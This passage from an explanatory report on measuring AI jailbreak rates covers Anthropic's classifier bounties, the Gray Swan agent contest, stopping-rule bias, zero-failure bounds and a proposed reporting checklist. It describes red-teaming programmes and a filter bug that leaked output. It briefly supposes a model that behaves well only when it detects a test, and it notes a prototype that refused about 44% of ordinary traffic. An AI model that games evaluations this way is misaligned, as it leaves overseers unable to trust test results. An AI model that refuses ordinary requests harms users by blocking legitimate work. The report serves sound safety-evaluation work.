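Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, since one that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. This is a fair criticism of the headline result, but Anthropic also paid for partial success, which gave participants a reason to report it. The programme paid out $95,000 without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions when the standard was half the detail an unprotected model gives. When the standard was the same detail as an unprotected model, no report contained answers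 to more than five.

Because payment depended on the grade, many of the highest-scoring reports earned points by collecting expected details without giving usable instructions. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the grading, rather than the filters, was the weakest part of the system. Participants also had no financial reason to improve an answer that had already reached half the detail, so the results at the stricter standard may understate what they could have achieved.

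One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic found that it relied on a deployment error that let participants receive up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after the output filter had flagged the answer. Anthropic didn't count it, which is reasonable for a test of the classifiers. It would have counted as a success in a test of the whole product, because an attacker can exploit a failure in any component.

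The prototype resisted jailbreaks, but it was also impractical for any commercial product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service.

### How Anthropic estimated the hours

Nobody timed the participants, and Sharma and colleagues estimated their working time from usage logs. They divided the logs into periods of equal length and counted a person as working throughout any period in which that person sent at least one query. The estimate depends heavily on the length of the period. Someone who sent one query at 9:05 and another at 9:50 would get credit for an hour with half-hour periods, but for 20 minutes with ten-minute periods.

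They chose the length that best matched the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. Each response earned $50 regardless of the hours reported, so participants had no financial reason to exaggerate. The estimate for the whole programme was 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,241 to 7,417). The "3,000 hours" in Anthropic's publicity is just below the lower end of that interval.

The interval deserves more trust than most because the researchers tested the method on survey responses they had held back. An ordinary 90% interval was much too narrow. To contain the true total 90% of the time, the interval had to run from roughly the 0.05th to the 99.95th percentile of the simulated estimates. This correction can't remove a bias that all the self-reports share, and the researchers acknowledge that people may have overstated their hours.

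Dividing the payout by the hours gives about $20 an hour, or between $13 and $29 across the interval. That is low pay for an experienced security researcher, though many participants may have cared more about the challenge or their reputation. Active participants averaged about 26 hours each, but if the work was as concentrated as on Wooyun, a dozen or so people may have done much of the serious searching.

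### The public challenge

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to get a classifier-protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. No one passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

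Anthropic announced prizes only on the third day: $10,000 for the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It is unclear whether the prizes led to the breaks that followed, because participants had also had more time to learn and there was no comparison group without a prize.

Anthropic reports 339 participants, but its chart shows the same number passing the first question, so the total seems to leave out everyone who tried that question and failed. Four in 339 is 1.2%. If the total does leave those people out, the share of everyone who tried must be lower.

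The challenge also shows that the price paid for a flaw can differ greatly from the cost of finding it. Anthropic paid a $20,000 prize for the universal jailbreak, and its payments to the four successful participants totaled $55,000. At $50 an hour, the 3,700 hours worked by all participants would have cost $185,000. The winner's work may have cost far less than $20,000.

Participants found one universal jailbreak here and none in the earlier programme, but that doesn't mean the second system was weaker. The questions were different, anyone could join, and an automatic grader gave immediate feedback, whereas the earlier programme allowed a single retry. Standards for success also vary. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes a later version of the filters, reports more than 1,700 hours of red teaming in which no attack got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an undefended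 model's. An attack that got half the detail on every question would have earned the full bounty in the first programme but wouldn't count against this result.

### Prizes in the 2025 agent challenge

The UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan combined several payment rules in their contest of March and April 2025, which produced the 1.8 million attacks on agents built from 22 models. According to Gray Swan (2025), participants tried to elicit 44 harmful behaviours, and 161 people shared $171,800. Participants could win prizes for overall rank, for finding many breaks, for being first to break a particular model on a particular behaviour, and for noticing models refusing harmless requests. There were also prizes for newcomers.

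The overall ranking counted unique breaks, so repeating a successful attack didn't help. The top five participants all finished with exactly 924, and speed decided their order. That was almost certainly the maximum, since 44 behaviours on 21 models gives 924. The ranking could no longer show which of the five was the strongest attacker, and none of them could raise their count by searching for more breaks.

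Rank also determined only a small part of the pay. The top ten participants earned about $53,700 in total, including $10,000 for their places, and the person in fourth place earned the most. To work out what participants were aiming for, a reader would need the rules and amounts for every prize.

Paying for unique breaks can lower the violation rate. Suppose attempts succeed 50% of the time on one goal and 1% of the time on another. A participant who tries both equally often will succeed about 25% of the time. One who moves on after breaking each goal will need about two attempts for the first and 100 for the second, or two breaks in 102 attempts, a rate of about 2%. The rate is lower even though the goals are no harder, because the second participant makes nearly all their attempts on the harder goal.

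The contest's results fit this pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on had the lowest violation rate, at 1.47% of 110,089 chats, and Llama 3.3 70B had the highest, at 6.49% of 76,228. Participants may have spent more attempts on Claude because they had already broken Llama. The order of the two models is probably right, but a test with equal attempts at every goal could give very different rates for both.

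Two models joined near the end of the contest. One of them, OpenAI's o3, had a rate of 2.50% over 13,958 chats, compared with 2.41% for GPT-4o over 100,109. By the time o3 joined, participants had practised for weeks and could reuse attacks that had worked on other models, but they had less time to develop new ones for it. The difference of 0.09 percentage points therefore can't show which model was harder to break.

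### What an unclaimed bounty shows

An unclaimed bounty could mean that the system is hard to break or that nobody capable tried. The more likely it is that a capable attacker took part, the stronger the evidence that the system is hard to break.

Suppose a system is equally likely to be weak or strong before the test, and a capable attacker who makes a serious attempt breaks a weak system 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. If such an attacker definitely took part, an unclaimed bounty raises the probability that the system is strong from 50% to 90%. If there was only a 20% chance that one took part, the bounty would go unclaimed 98% of the time for a strong system and 82% of the time for a weak one, so an unclaimed bounty raises the probability only to 54%.

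There is some reason to expect that people will look for flaws in ordinary software when a bounty is offered. FutureCIO's *Bug bounty programs are on the rise* cites a 2019 HackerOne report in which 77% of new programmes received a valid bug report within 24 hours. Months without one after a similar launch would be unusual. But these bug reports cover every kind of flaw, and most are not rated as severe, whereas a universal jailbreak is a single difficult target.

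The number of registered users is a poor measure of participation. Trail of Bits notes HackerOne's boast that more than 300,000 people had signed up. Fewer than half of the people Anthropic invited became active. The supply of attackers can also change. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to red-team frontier models, because attacks on agents require more technical skill. If a prize went unclaimed in 2026, the search for a winning attack may therefore have been weaker than it was for the same prize in 2024, although the models had also become more robust.

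Developers can make an unclaimed bounty more informative by recording how many people seriously tried to win it, how many hours they worked, and whether they had broken comparable systems before. They could also plant a known weakness in the system, or offer the same reward for breaking a reference model. If participants quickly find the weakness or break the reference model but don't claim the main bounty, capable people clearly took part. If they fail at this too, the developer has learned very little about the system.

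## Stopping rules and tests that find nothing

A bounty that pays only for the first break gives testers a reason to stop as soon as they succeed. A team with a fixed budget may keep testing until the budget runs out, and a developer may interrupt a test to patch a weakness. If all three divide successes by attempts, they can report quite different violation rates for the same system.

### Stopping at the first success

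Suppose every attempt has the same independent chance of success, *p*. If a team always makes 100 attempts, the share that succeed will equal *p* on average. If the team instead stops at its first success, on attempt *N*, that share is 1/*N*, which is higher than *p* on average.

The chance that the first success comes at attempt *n* is *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). Multiplying this by 1/*n* and adding up over all values of *n* gives the average reported rate:

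*p* × [1 + (1 − *p*)/2 + (1 − *p*)²/3 + …] = *p* ln(1/*p*) / (1 − *p*)

A true rate of 1% therefore produces an average estimate of 4.7%. Tests that happen to succeed early cause most of the error, since a success on the first attempt counts as a rate of 100%. Fewer than 10% of tests succeed within ten attempts, but they contribute about 60% of the average.

The relative error is larger for safer systems. A true rate of 10% looks like 25.6%, and 0.1% looks like 0.69%. Stopping at the first success therefore makes systems look more alike than they are. For example, a tenfold difference between true rates of 10% and 1% shrinks to about 5.5-fold.

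These are the average reported rates under several stopping rules when the true rate is 1%:

| When each test stops | Average of successes / attempts |
|---|---|
| After exactly 100 attempts | 1.0% |
| At the first success | 4.7% |
| At the first success or after 100 attempts | 4.4% |
| The same, leaving out tests with no success | 7.0% |
| At the fifth success | 1.2% |

A time limit on its own biases the rate little if successes and failures take equally long. If successful conversations take longer, the limit will cut off more of them and the rate will be too low. A time limit also doesn't remove the bias from stopping at the first success, as the third row shows for a limit of 100 attempts. Leaving out the tests with no success makes that bias worse, just as dropping censored times does.

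The simplest remedy is to divide total successes by total attempts across all tests, including those that found nothing. With many tests, this gives a rate close to 1% under every rule in the table, assuming all the tests have the same *p*. If some goals are harder than others, the pooled rate will be lower than the average rate across goals, as it is in contests that pay only for unique breaks.

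### Stopping after several successes

A team can also decide in advance to stop at its *r*-th success. Mendo (2010), in *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling*, credits this rule to J. B. S. Haldane, who discussed it in 1945. If *r* is at least 2, the unbiased estimate is

(*r* − 1) / (*N* − 1)

The formula leaves out the last attempt, which is always a success because the test stops on one. If the fifth success comes at attempt 401, the estimate is 4/400, or 1%, instead of 5/401, or about 1.25%.

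The chance that the *r*-th success comes at attempt *n* is C(*n* − 1, *r* − 1) *p*^*r* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *r*). Multiplying this by the estimate, (*r* − 1)/(*n* − 1), gives *p* times the chance that success *r* − 1 comes at attempt *n* − 1. Those chances add up to 1 over all *n*, so the average estimate is *p*. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (2024) uses the same identity to estimate odds.

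The formula fails when *r* is 1. The only unbiased estimate is then 100% if the first attempt succeeds and 0% otherwise, which is useless.

If testing stops at the *r*th success and *r* is at least 3, the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimated rate is less than 1/√(*r* − 2) of the true rate. With ten successes, it is below 36% of the true rate, however rare success is. A fixed test of 1,000 attempts can't guarantee this, because it would average only one success at a true rate of 0.1%. But ten successes take an average of 1,000 attempts at a rate of 1% and 10,000 at 0.1%, so a team testing a robust system may never finish.

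### Stopping after a patch

If a developer patches a system during a test, the attempts before and after the patch target two different systems. The timing of the patch can also make it look effective when it isn't. Suppose a team attacks a system until its first success, the developer applies a patch that does nothing, and the team then makes 100 new attempts. If the true rate is 1% throughout, the measured rate will average 4.7% before the patch and 1% after it.

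Retesting until the system passes is a more serious problem. A system with a 3% violation rate has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 attempts without a violation. If the developer applies a useless patch after each failed round of 100 attempts and allows up to ten rounds, the chance of at least one clean round is 39%. Readers of a report that described only the last round could not tell that earlier rounds had failed.

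### Looking at results early

Testers often want to stop once the answer seems clear. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the guarantee of an ordinary 95% confidence interval holds at a sample size chosen in advance but can fail if the results determine when testing ends.

*Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) used simulations of six equally good models to measure how repeated checks affect error rates. Two standard methods, designed to err at most 5% of the time, gave a wrong ranking in 30% to 51% of runs with 200 checks during each run. With a single planned check, the same methods erred in 3.3% and 3.6% of runs. A test designed for repeated checks erred in 1.6% of runs with 200 checks.

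The solution is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate at every look simultaneously. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) traces the idea back to Darling and Robbins in 1967. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, give a version for counts. In its simplest form, which treats all rates as equally plausible beforehand, it reduces to one rule. After *k* successes in *n* attempts, keep every rate *p* for which

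C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) > 0.05 / (*n* + 1)

The left side is the chance of exactly *k* successes at that rate. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes the reasoning behind such methods as a bet against a hypothesis, in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. The chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20 in a fair game is at most 1 in 20, so a tester can reject a rate if a bet against it multiplies the stake by 20 at any point.

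After five successes in 500 attempts, the rule gives an interval from 0.09% to 3.8%. An ordinary interval for a test fixed at 500 attempts runs from 0.3% to 2.3%, so allowing testers to stop at any time makes the interval nearly twice as wide.

In return, a clear result can end the test early. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) stops as soon as the interval lies entirely above or below a chosen limit. With Lindon and Malek's interval and a limit of 1%, this rule would fail a system that attackers broke five times in the first 70 attempts, and would pass a system after 984 attempts if none succeeded.

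### Whether the stopping rule should matter

Statisticians disagree about whether the stopping rule should affect the conclusion. *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability* (Fletcher, 2023) gives an example with fruit flies that works equally well with attacks. Two teams each make 12 attempts and succeed three times. The first had planned to make 12 attempts, and the second had planned to stop at its third success. The usual test calculates the chance of a result at least this low if the true rate were 50%, which is about 7% for the first team and 3% for the second. At the conventional 5% threshold, only the second team can reject a rate of 50%.

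Supporters of the likelihood principle find this absurd. They hold that all the evidence in the data lies in the likelihood function, which gives the probability of the observed data for each possible rate. This function is proportional to *p*³(1 − *p*)⁹ for both teams. Both teams saw the same results, and on this view, what they would have done after a different result is not evidence about the system. Most Bayesians agree. The statistician Jimmie Savage, quoted in *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018), recalled that he thought the idea "a scandal" when he first heard it in 1952, but later found it "patently right".

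The other side cares about how often a procedure misleads people. *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (Mayo, 2025) discusses a researcher who keeps collecting data until the result is significant at the 5% level. This researcher is certain to reject the hypothesis eventually even if it is true, so a significant result obtained this way is poor evidence against it. Fletcher argues that the objection doesn't depend on conventional statistics, because anyone who thinks evidence should come from a reasonably reliable procedure has to reject the principle that stopping rules are irrelevant.

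The two sides disagree less in practice than in theory. Neither would average the 1/*N* figures from separate tests. With 20 successes in 2,000 attempts, the maximum-likelihood estimate is 1.00%, and the unbiased estimate is 0.95% if testers stopped at the twentieth success. Both sides also need to know whether testers stopped because of something missing from the log, such as an unrecorded practice session.

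*Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* (2017) adds that Bayesians can have practical reasons to care about stopping rules, because how they make decisions may influence which rules other people choose. A regulator who ignored stopping rules would give developers an incentive to choose ones that make their systems look safer.

### What a clean result rules out

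If *n* independent attempts all fail, the estimated violation rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. The chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications, and credited the formula to Hanley. FAR.AI used it to set a lower bound on the cost of breaking models for which it found no universal jailbreak.

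AdvBench has 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses them all, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its violation rate of 3/520, or about 0.6%. The exact limit is 0.57%, which would mean about 5,700 violations in a million similar requests. A single refusal rules out only violation rates above 95%. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeating unchanged requests raised the success rate to 50%, as scored by a model judge.

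A tester can stop a run with no successful attacks at any point without invalidating this limit, provided that a success would have ended the test as a failure. If the true rate were above 0.57%, the chance of seeing 0 successes in 520 attempts would be less than 5%. The limit no longer holds if a success leads to a patch and the count restarts. A tester who might have continued after a success and stopped at any later point needs a confidence sequence, which gives a limit of about 1.8% for 0 in 520.

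An upper limit is also a poor forecast of the violation rate, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that using upper limits out of caution can backfire in later decisions. A model with no violations in 100 attempts has an upper limit of 3%, while one with five in 1,000 has an upper limit of about 1%. Ranking the models by upper limit would favor the second only because it was tested more. The paper recommends using what is already known about the likely rate and considering the whole range of plausible values.

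### Why related attempts carry less information

The rule of three assumes that the attempts are independent. Red-team requests often come in families, such as ten rewordings of one question, and a model that refuses one rewording will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this with the effective sample size:

*n*_eff = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Here *m* is the number of attempts in each family and ρ is the correlation between attempts in the same family. Every attempt counts in full if ρ is 0, and each family counts as one attempt if ρ is 1. For 520 requests in families of ten, a correlation of only 0.1 reduces the effective sample size to 274. Timm and colleagues use a related measure to give less weight to near-duplicate jailbreaks.

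Some measured correlations are much higher. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found a median correlation of about 0.75 between repeated runs of the same coding problem.

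Repeating one request never yields more than 1/ρ effective attempts, where ρ is the correlation between the results of the repeats. When ρ is 0.75, the limit is about 1.3. The same limit applies to repeated ratings from one judge. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings of each item from the same model. For the most correlated model on one dataset, the ten were equivalent to 1.116 independent ratings, and the researchers estimated that 20 would be equivalent to 1.123.

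Testers therefore usually learn more about the average violation rate from new goals than from extra attempts at old ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of a score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from randomness in the answers. Asking each question more than once reduces only the second part. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, asking each question four times halves the total variance, but even unlimited repetition can't reduce it by more than two thirds.

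Error bars also need to account for the families. If all families are the same size, a tester can average the results within each one and calculate the standard error from those averages. Miller uses clustered standard errors, which work for families of any size. This method made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. The test's 9,622 questions were therefore about as informative as 1,030 independent ones.

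Related requests are less of a problem when testers compare two models on the same requests. They can subtract one model's result from the other's on each request and calculate the standard error of the differences, so that the effect of requests that are hard for both models largely cancels out. If the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing the results this way halves the variance of the difference.

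When a test finds no violations, the beta-binomial model is better suited to setting an upper limit on the violation rate than the rule of three with the effective sample size. Kaur advises against using the effective sample size this way because it describes variance, not the chance of seeing no violations. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives the beta-binomial formula for the chance that a group of correlated attempts all fail. For 52 families of ten attempts with a correlation of 0.1, the formula gives an upper limit of about 0.8%, compared with 1.1% from the rule of three with 274 effective attempts and 0.57% for independent attempts.

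Kaur also describes an older case in which the unit of analysis was unclear. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, while the rate per response could be from 0.24% (if one response was harmful in each case) to 1.2% (if all five were).

### How much a clean result should change beliefs

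The upper limit shows which rates a clean result makes implausible. Kaur's 2026 analysis asks how far the result should change someone's belief that a system is dangerous. It compares two hypotheses: the violation rate is a worrying *p*ᵤ, or it is an acceptable *p*ₛ. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

Λ₀ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]^*n*

Multiplying the prior odds of the worrying hypothesis by Λ₀ gives the new odds. Suppose the two hypotheses start out equally likely. If their rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 520 requests lowers the probability of the worrying hypothesis from 50% to about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the probability falls only to about 43%, because a system with either rate would probably have passed.

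Kaur calls the largest change in belief that a procedure can produce within its budget its evidential ceiling. For a benchmark, a clean result is the strongest possible evidence of safety. The table gives the number of independent requests needed for several standards, with the acceptable rate set at half the worrying one:

| Standard for a clean result | Worrying rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
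|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of danger | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A dangerous system passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cuts the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The standard of evidence for release should depend on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, a test that finds no violations must cut the odds that the model is unsafe a hundredfold to justify release.

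Kaur takes 100,000 requests as the largest feasible benchmark. Even zero violations in that many requests can't halve the odds of danger if the worrying rate is below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. Kaur concludes that developers should use other kinds of evidence for such rare harms. The exact boundary depends on the assumptions, but choosing a much lower acceptable rate would at most halve the number of requests needed.

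Kaur also claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single violation. With 520 requests, this is true for worrying rates above 0.13%. But above 0.27%, a single violation is also evidence for the safer hypothesis, because the worrying one predicts more violations. At a worrying rate of 1%, for example, a clean result cuts the odds of danger by a factor of 13.7 and a single violation cuts them by a factor of 6.8. The worrying rate must therefore be between 0.13% and 0.27% for a single violation to be evidence of danger and a clean result to be stronger evidence of safety.

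### The audit of eight test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 items. If the worrying rate is 1%, seven of the eight are large enough that a dangerous system would pass less than 5% of the time. None is large enough if the worrying rate is 0.1%. A system with that rate would have a 59% chance of a clean result on AdvBench and a 73% chance on StrongREJECT, which has 313 requests.

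Comparing two models is harder than setting a limit on one model's violation rate. If one model fails on 1% of requests and another on 0.5%, AdvBench has a 22.6% chance of detecting the difference and HarmBench an 18.7% chance. Across the eight suites, the chance ranges from 14.9% to 59.3%. An 80% chance would require about 3,679 requests for each model. These figures assume that the two models' results are independent. Testing both models on the same requests could give a higher chance of detecting the difference if they tend to fail on the same ones.

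The audit is a calculation from the size of each suite and does not measure its quality. XSTest, one of the eight, includes 250 safe requests to test whether models refuse too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. A clean result on either would be weak evidence that a model resists jailbreaks, however large the suite.

### Attacks that break safe and unsafe models alike

The same formula works for a whole attack procedure, such as a week of expert red teaming. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the procedure breaks an unsafe model and *q*₀ the chance that it breaks an acceptably safe one. If *n* independent runs all fail, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]^*n*. Kaur measures a procedure's discrimination by how far one failed run moves the odds:

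| Chance of breaking an unsafe model | Chance of breaking a safe model | Effect of one failed run on the odds of danger |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | Divides them by 9 |
| 90% | 85% | Divides them by 1.5 |
| 90% | 90% | None |

All three procedures have a 90% success rate against unsafe models, but neither a success nor a failure of the last one helps distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. If the worrying violation rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, one failed run of the first procedure provides as much evidence as about 4,400 benchmark requests with no violations.

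Both chances are hard to measure. Testers can estimate *q*₁ by attacking a reference model they know is unsafe. Estimating *q*₀ requires a model they know is acceptably safe, and for universal jailbreaks there may not be one. Kaur's percentages are illustrations, and no published procedure has measured both chances.

### Where adaptive testing strains the assumptions

Kaur's calculations depend above all on independent trials. In adaptive testing, each message depends on the answers to earlier ones, so Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 messages. A second trial needs a different person, or a program with a new random seed, to start with nothing carried over from the first.

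Even separate campaigns may not be independent. If a campaign fails 90% of the time against a safe model and 10% of the time against a dangerous one, five independent failures would divide the odds of danger by 9⁵, or 59,049. But if all five attackers learned from the same papers and would miss the same weakness, their campaigns might succeed or fail together. If they always did, the five failures would divide the odds only by 9.

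Adaptive attackers may also find rare failures much faster than random sampling would. A good search program might need only a few hundred queries to find a weakness that appears in one random request in 100,000. Kaur acknowledges that this would move the boundary below which tests provide little information, and calls it the most important open question for the analysis. There is reason to expect it, because in Nasr and colleagues' tests an adaptive search often broke GPT-5 Mini where a fixed attack always failed. The rule of three would have given an upper limit on the fixed attack's success rate, but that limit would not have applied to the search.

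The limit of 100,000 attempts is also less firm than it was, because cost alone no longer rules out tests twice that size. Participants in Gray Swan's Hazard Hunt sent more than 200,000 messages per model on average in 12 days, though the messages were not independent and so provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials.

If a model can detect tests and behaves well whenever it does, 100,000 clean answers may reveal little more than one, because they all depend on that detection.

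## A reporting standard for violation rates

Readers could allow for differences in judges, attackers and stopping rules if testers published how they obtained their rates. Medical researchers faced a similar problem with clinical trials, and many now follow the CONSORT guidelines, a checklist of what a trial report should contain. The checklist covers how the researchers assigned patients to treatments and how many dropped out.

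A checklist for reporting violation rates needs ten items, each with a minimum and a full version. The minimum version helps readers work out what the rate estimates. The full version also lets readers count the results again or compare them with another team's.

| Item | Problem if it is missing | Minimum | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Readers confuse protected and unprotected systems | Exact version, test dates, safeguards, tools, thinking mode | Also the system prompt, sampling settings and results for every configuration tested |
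| Goals | Easy or harmless goals change the rate | Source, number in each category, and any goals removed | Also results by category, goals that are rewordings of each other, and the goal texts or an outside review of them |
| Success criterion and judge | The judge errs more on one model than another | Written criterion, and error rates for each model from a human-checked sample | Also the labelled sample, agreement between people, and corrected rates |
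| Unit | One attempt and 100 attempts look like the same measure | Definition of an attempt, and success at 1, 10 and 100 | Also the result of every attempt at each goal, in order |
| Attacker | Weak attacks make a weak system look strong | Number of people, experience, tools, access, and whether attacks were adaptive | Also past results on other systems, and attacks known beforehand |
| Effort | Averages leave out the attackers who failed | Budget, and how many attackers succeeded and failed | Also hours, queries and costs for every attacker, with the reason each one stopped |
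| Payment | Rewards change which goals people attack, and for how long | What earned money, and how much | Also the total paid and the number of serious participants |
| Stopping and patches | Stopping early raises the rate, and useless patches seem to work | Rule for ending the test, and the date of every patch | Also separate results for every round, and all excluded runs |
| Uncertainty | Related attempts look like independent evidence | 95% interval that allows for related attempts | Also the uncertainty from judge errors |
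| Reference model | Readers confuse a skilled attacker with a weak target | Whether the team attacked one | Full results on a fixed model under the same conditions |

Success at 1 is the better guide to mass attacks, and success at 100 is the better guide to persistent ones. Testers can use success at 10 to check any curve fitted to the other two figures. If attempts are independent, testers can calculate success at 10 from all 100 attempts at each goal. If the attacker learns from one attempt to the next, testers should use only the first ten, because the attacker is better informed in later attempts.

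Results on a reference model belong in the full set because readers can interpret a violation rate without them, but readers do need them to compare the rate with another team's.

Testers should record everything in the full set even if they plan to publish only the minimum, because they can't recreate a log from memory if they later decide to release more. No item on the list can show whether a model behaved better because it noticed the test.

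### A complete entry

In this invented example, an outside laboratory tests a chatbot called Heron 2. An automated attacker tries to achieve 200 harmful goals, and eight people separately look for a universal jailbreak.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Heron 2, version of 3 November 2026, through the public API. Input and output filters on, no tools, default settings, no system prompt. Tested 5 to 20 November. |
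| Goals | 200 goals, written for this test: 100 fraud, 60 cyber, 40 chemical weapons. No two are rewordings of each other. The laboratory dropped 14 other drafts because two outside experts disagreed about whether they were harmful. Those experts hold the full list. |
| Success criterion | The answer gives specific help that an attacker could use towards the goal. |
| Judge | The automated judge flagged 612 of 20,000 attempts, and people confirmed 530. In a random sample of 1,000 attempts that the judge had passed, people found two violations, which suggests that it missed about 39 in total. Estimated miss rate 7%, false positive rate 0.4%. On the reference model: 9% and 0.6%. Two people labelled every checked attempt and agreed on 94%. |
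| Unit | One attempt is a conversation of up to ten user messages, with nothing carried over to the next. 100 attempts per goal. |
| Results (confirmed violations) | Success at 1: 2.65%. Success at 10: 10.6%. Success at 100: 30.0%. Goals achieved: 45 of 100 fraud, 12 of 60 cyber, 3 of 40 chemical. |
| Successes per goal | None on 140 goals, 1 on 30 goals, 5 on 20 goals, 40 on 10 goals. Ordered log available. |
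| Attackers | Automated: an open-weight model that adapts within a conversation and has trained on neither target. People: eight red-teamers, each of whom had already found a universal jailbreak for another product. All used ordinary accounts and saw only final answers. |
| Effort | Automated: $1,200 in API charges. People: up to 40 hours each to find a universal jailbreak for the cyber goals. Three succeeded, after 6, 15 and 31 hours. One left after 22 hours because of illness. Four used all 40 hours. Estimated chance of a break within 40 hours: 40%. Restricted mean: 31.3 hours. |
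| Payment | $90 an hour, with no bonus for success. Total for Heron 2: $21,060. |
| Stopping and patches | The automated attacker always made 100 attempts per goal. People stopped at their first universal jailbreak or at 40 hours. No patches. The laboratory repeated 41 runs that had crashed. |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals, with goals as the unit: 1.4% to 3.9% at one attempt, 7.3% to 14.0% at ten, 24.1% to 36.7% at 100. For a break within 40 hours: 15% to 80%. None of these includes violations that the judge missed. |
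| Reference model | A fixed open-weight model, with the same goals, judge, attackers and budgets, in random order. Success at 1, 10 and 100: 11%, 33% and 60%. All eight people broke it, after 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 13 hours. |

At 100 attempts, the automated attacker's odds of achieving a goal were 0.43 against Heron 2 and 1.5 against the reference model, a ratio of 3.5. Another laboratory could calculate the same ratio for its own model. If the Rasch model holds, the two ratios would be comparable even if one attacker were much weaker than the other.

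The success rate at 100 attempts is sensitive to violations that the judge missed. If the 39 violations it probably missed all belong to different goals that count as unbroken, success at 100 would be almost 50% instead of 30%, whereas success at 1 would rise only from 2.65% to about 2.8%. A laboratory that cares about persistent attackers should therefore read more of the attempts on the 140 goals counted as unbroken.

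The intervals are wide because the test had only 200 goals and eight people. Treating the 20,000 attempts as independent would have given an interval of 2.4% to 2.9% for a single attempt, which is less than a fifth as wide and greatly understates the uncertainty.

### What a reader can repair

A reader who has the number of successes for each goal can recalculate many of the results to match another laboratory's test. If that laboratory made only 25 attempts per goal, the reader can use the counts to calculate Heron 2's success rate at 25 attempts, which is 16.5%, and compare the two. If the other test had equal numbers of fraud, cyber and chemical goals, the reader can weight Heron 2's three categories equally, which lowers the success rate at 100 attempts from 30% to 24%.

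Readers can drop goals that turn out to be harmless, or widen the interval if some goals reword others. If the laboratory kept the responses, someone can rescore them with a different judge. Readers can use an ordered log to calculate the rate the team would have reported if it had stopped at the first success on each goal.

If testers don't record their effort, nobody can work it out later. Suppose the laboratory had reported that three people broke Heron 2 after 6, 15 and 31 hours and that five others failed, but not how long those five tried. The estimated chance of a break within 40 hours would be 100% if all five gave up before the sixth hour and 37.5% if they all used their full 40 hours, and readers couldn't tell from the published figures which had happened.

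Other gaps are just as permanent. Readers can't tell from the log whether a tester practised on the system before timing began, or whether the developer changed a filter halfway through without telling anyone. Repeating the test may be impossible once the developer has withdrawn that version of the model. If a study made only ten attempts per goal, readers can estimate success at 100 attempts only by extrapolating.

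Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the attack success rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the released code. They had to run new experiments for their case study because reanalysing logged data wasn't enough. Kaur gives a general reason for this, the data processing inequality from information theory, which implies that rescoring or regrouping a test's results can't add evidence the test never collected.

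### Existing guidance

NIST, the US standards agency, has acknowledged that many AI evaluations don't make clear what they measured. But most guidance so far covers tests of what models can do rather than how well they resist attack. Two texts come closest to a standard for violation rates.

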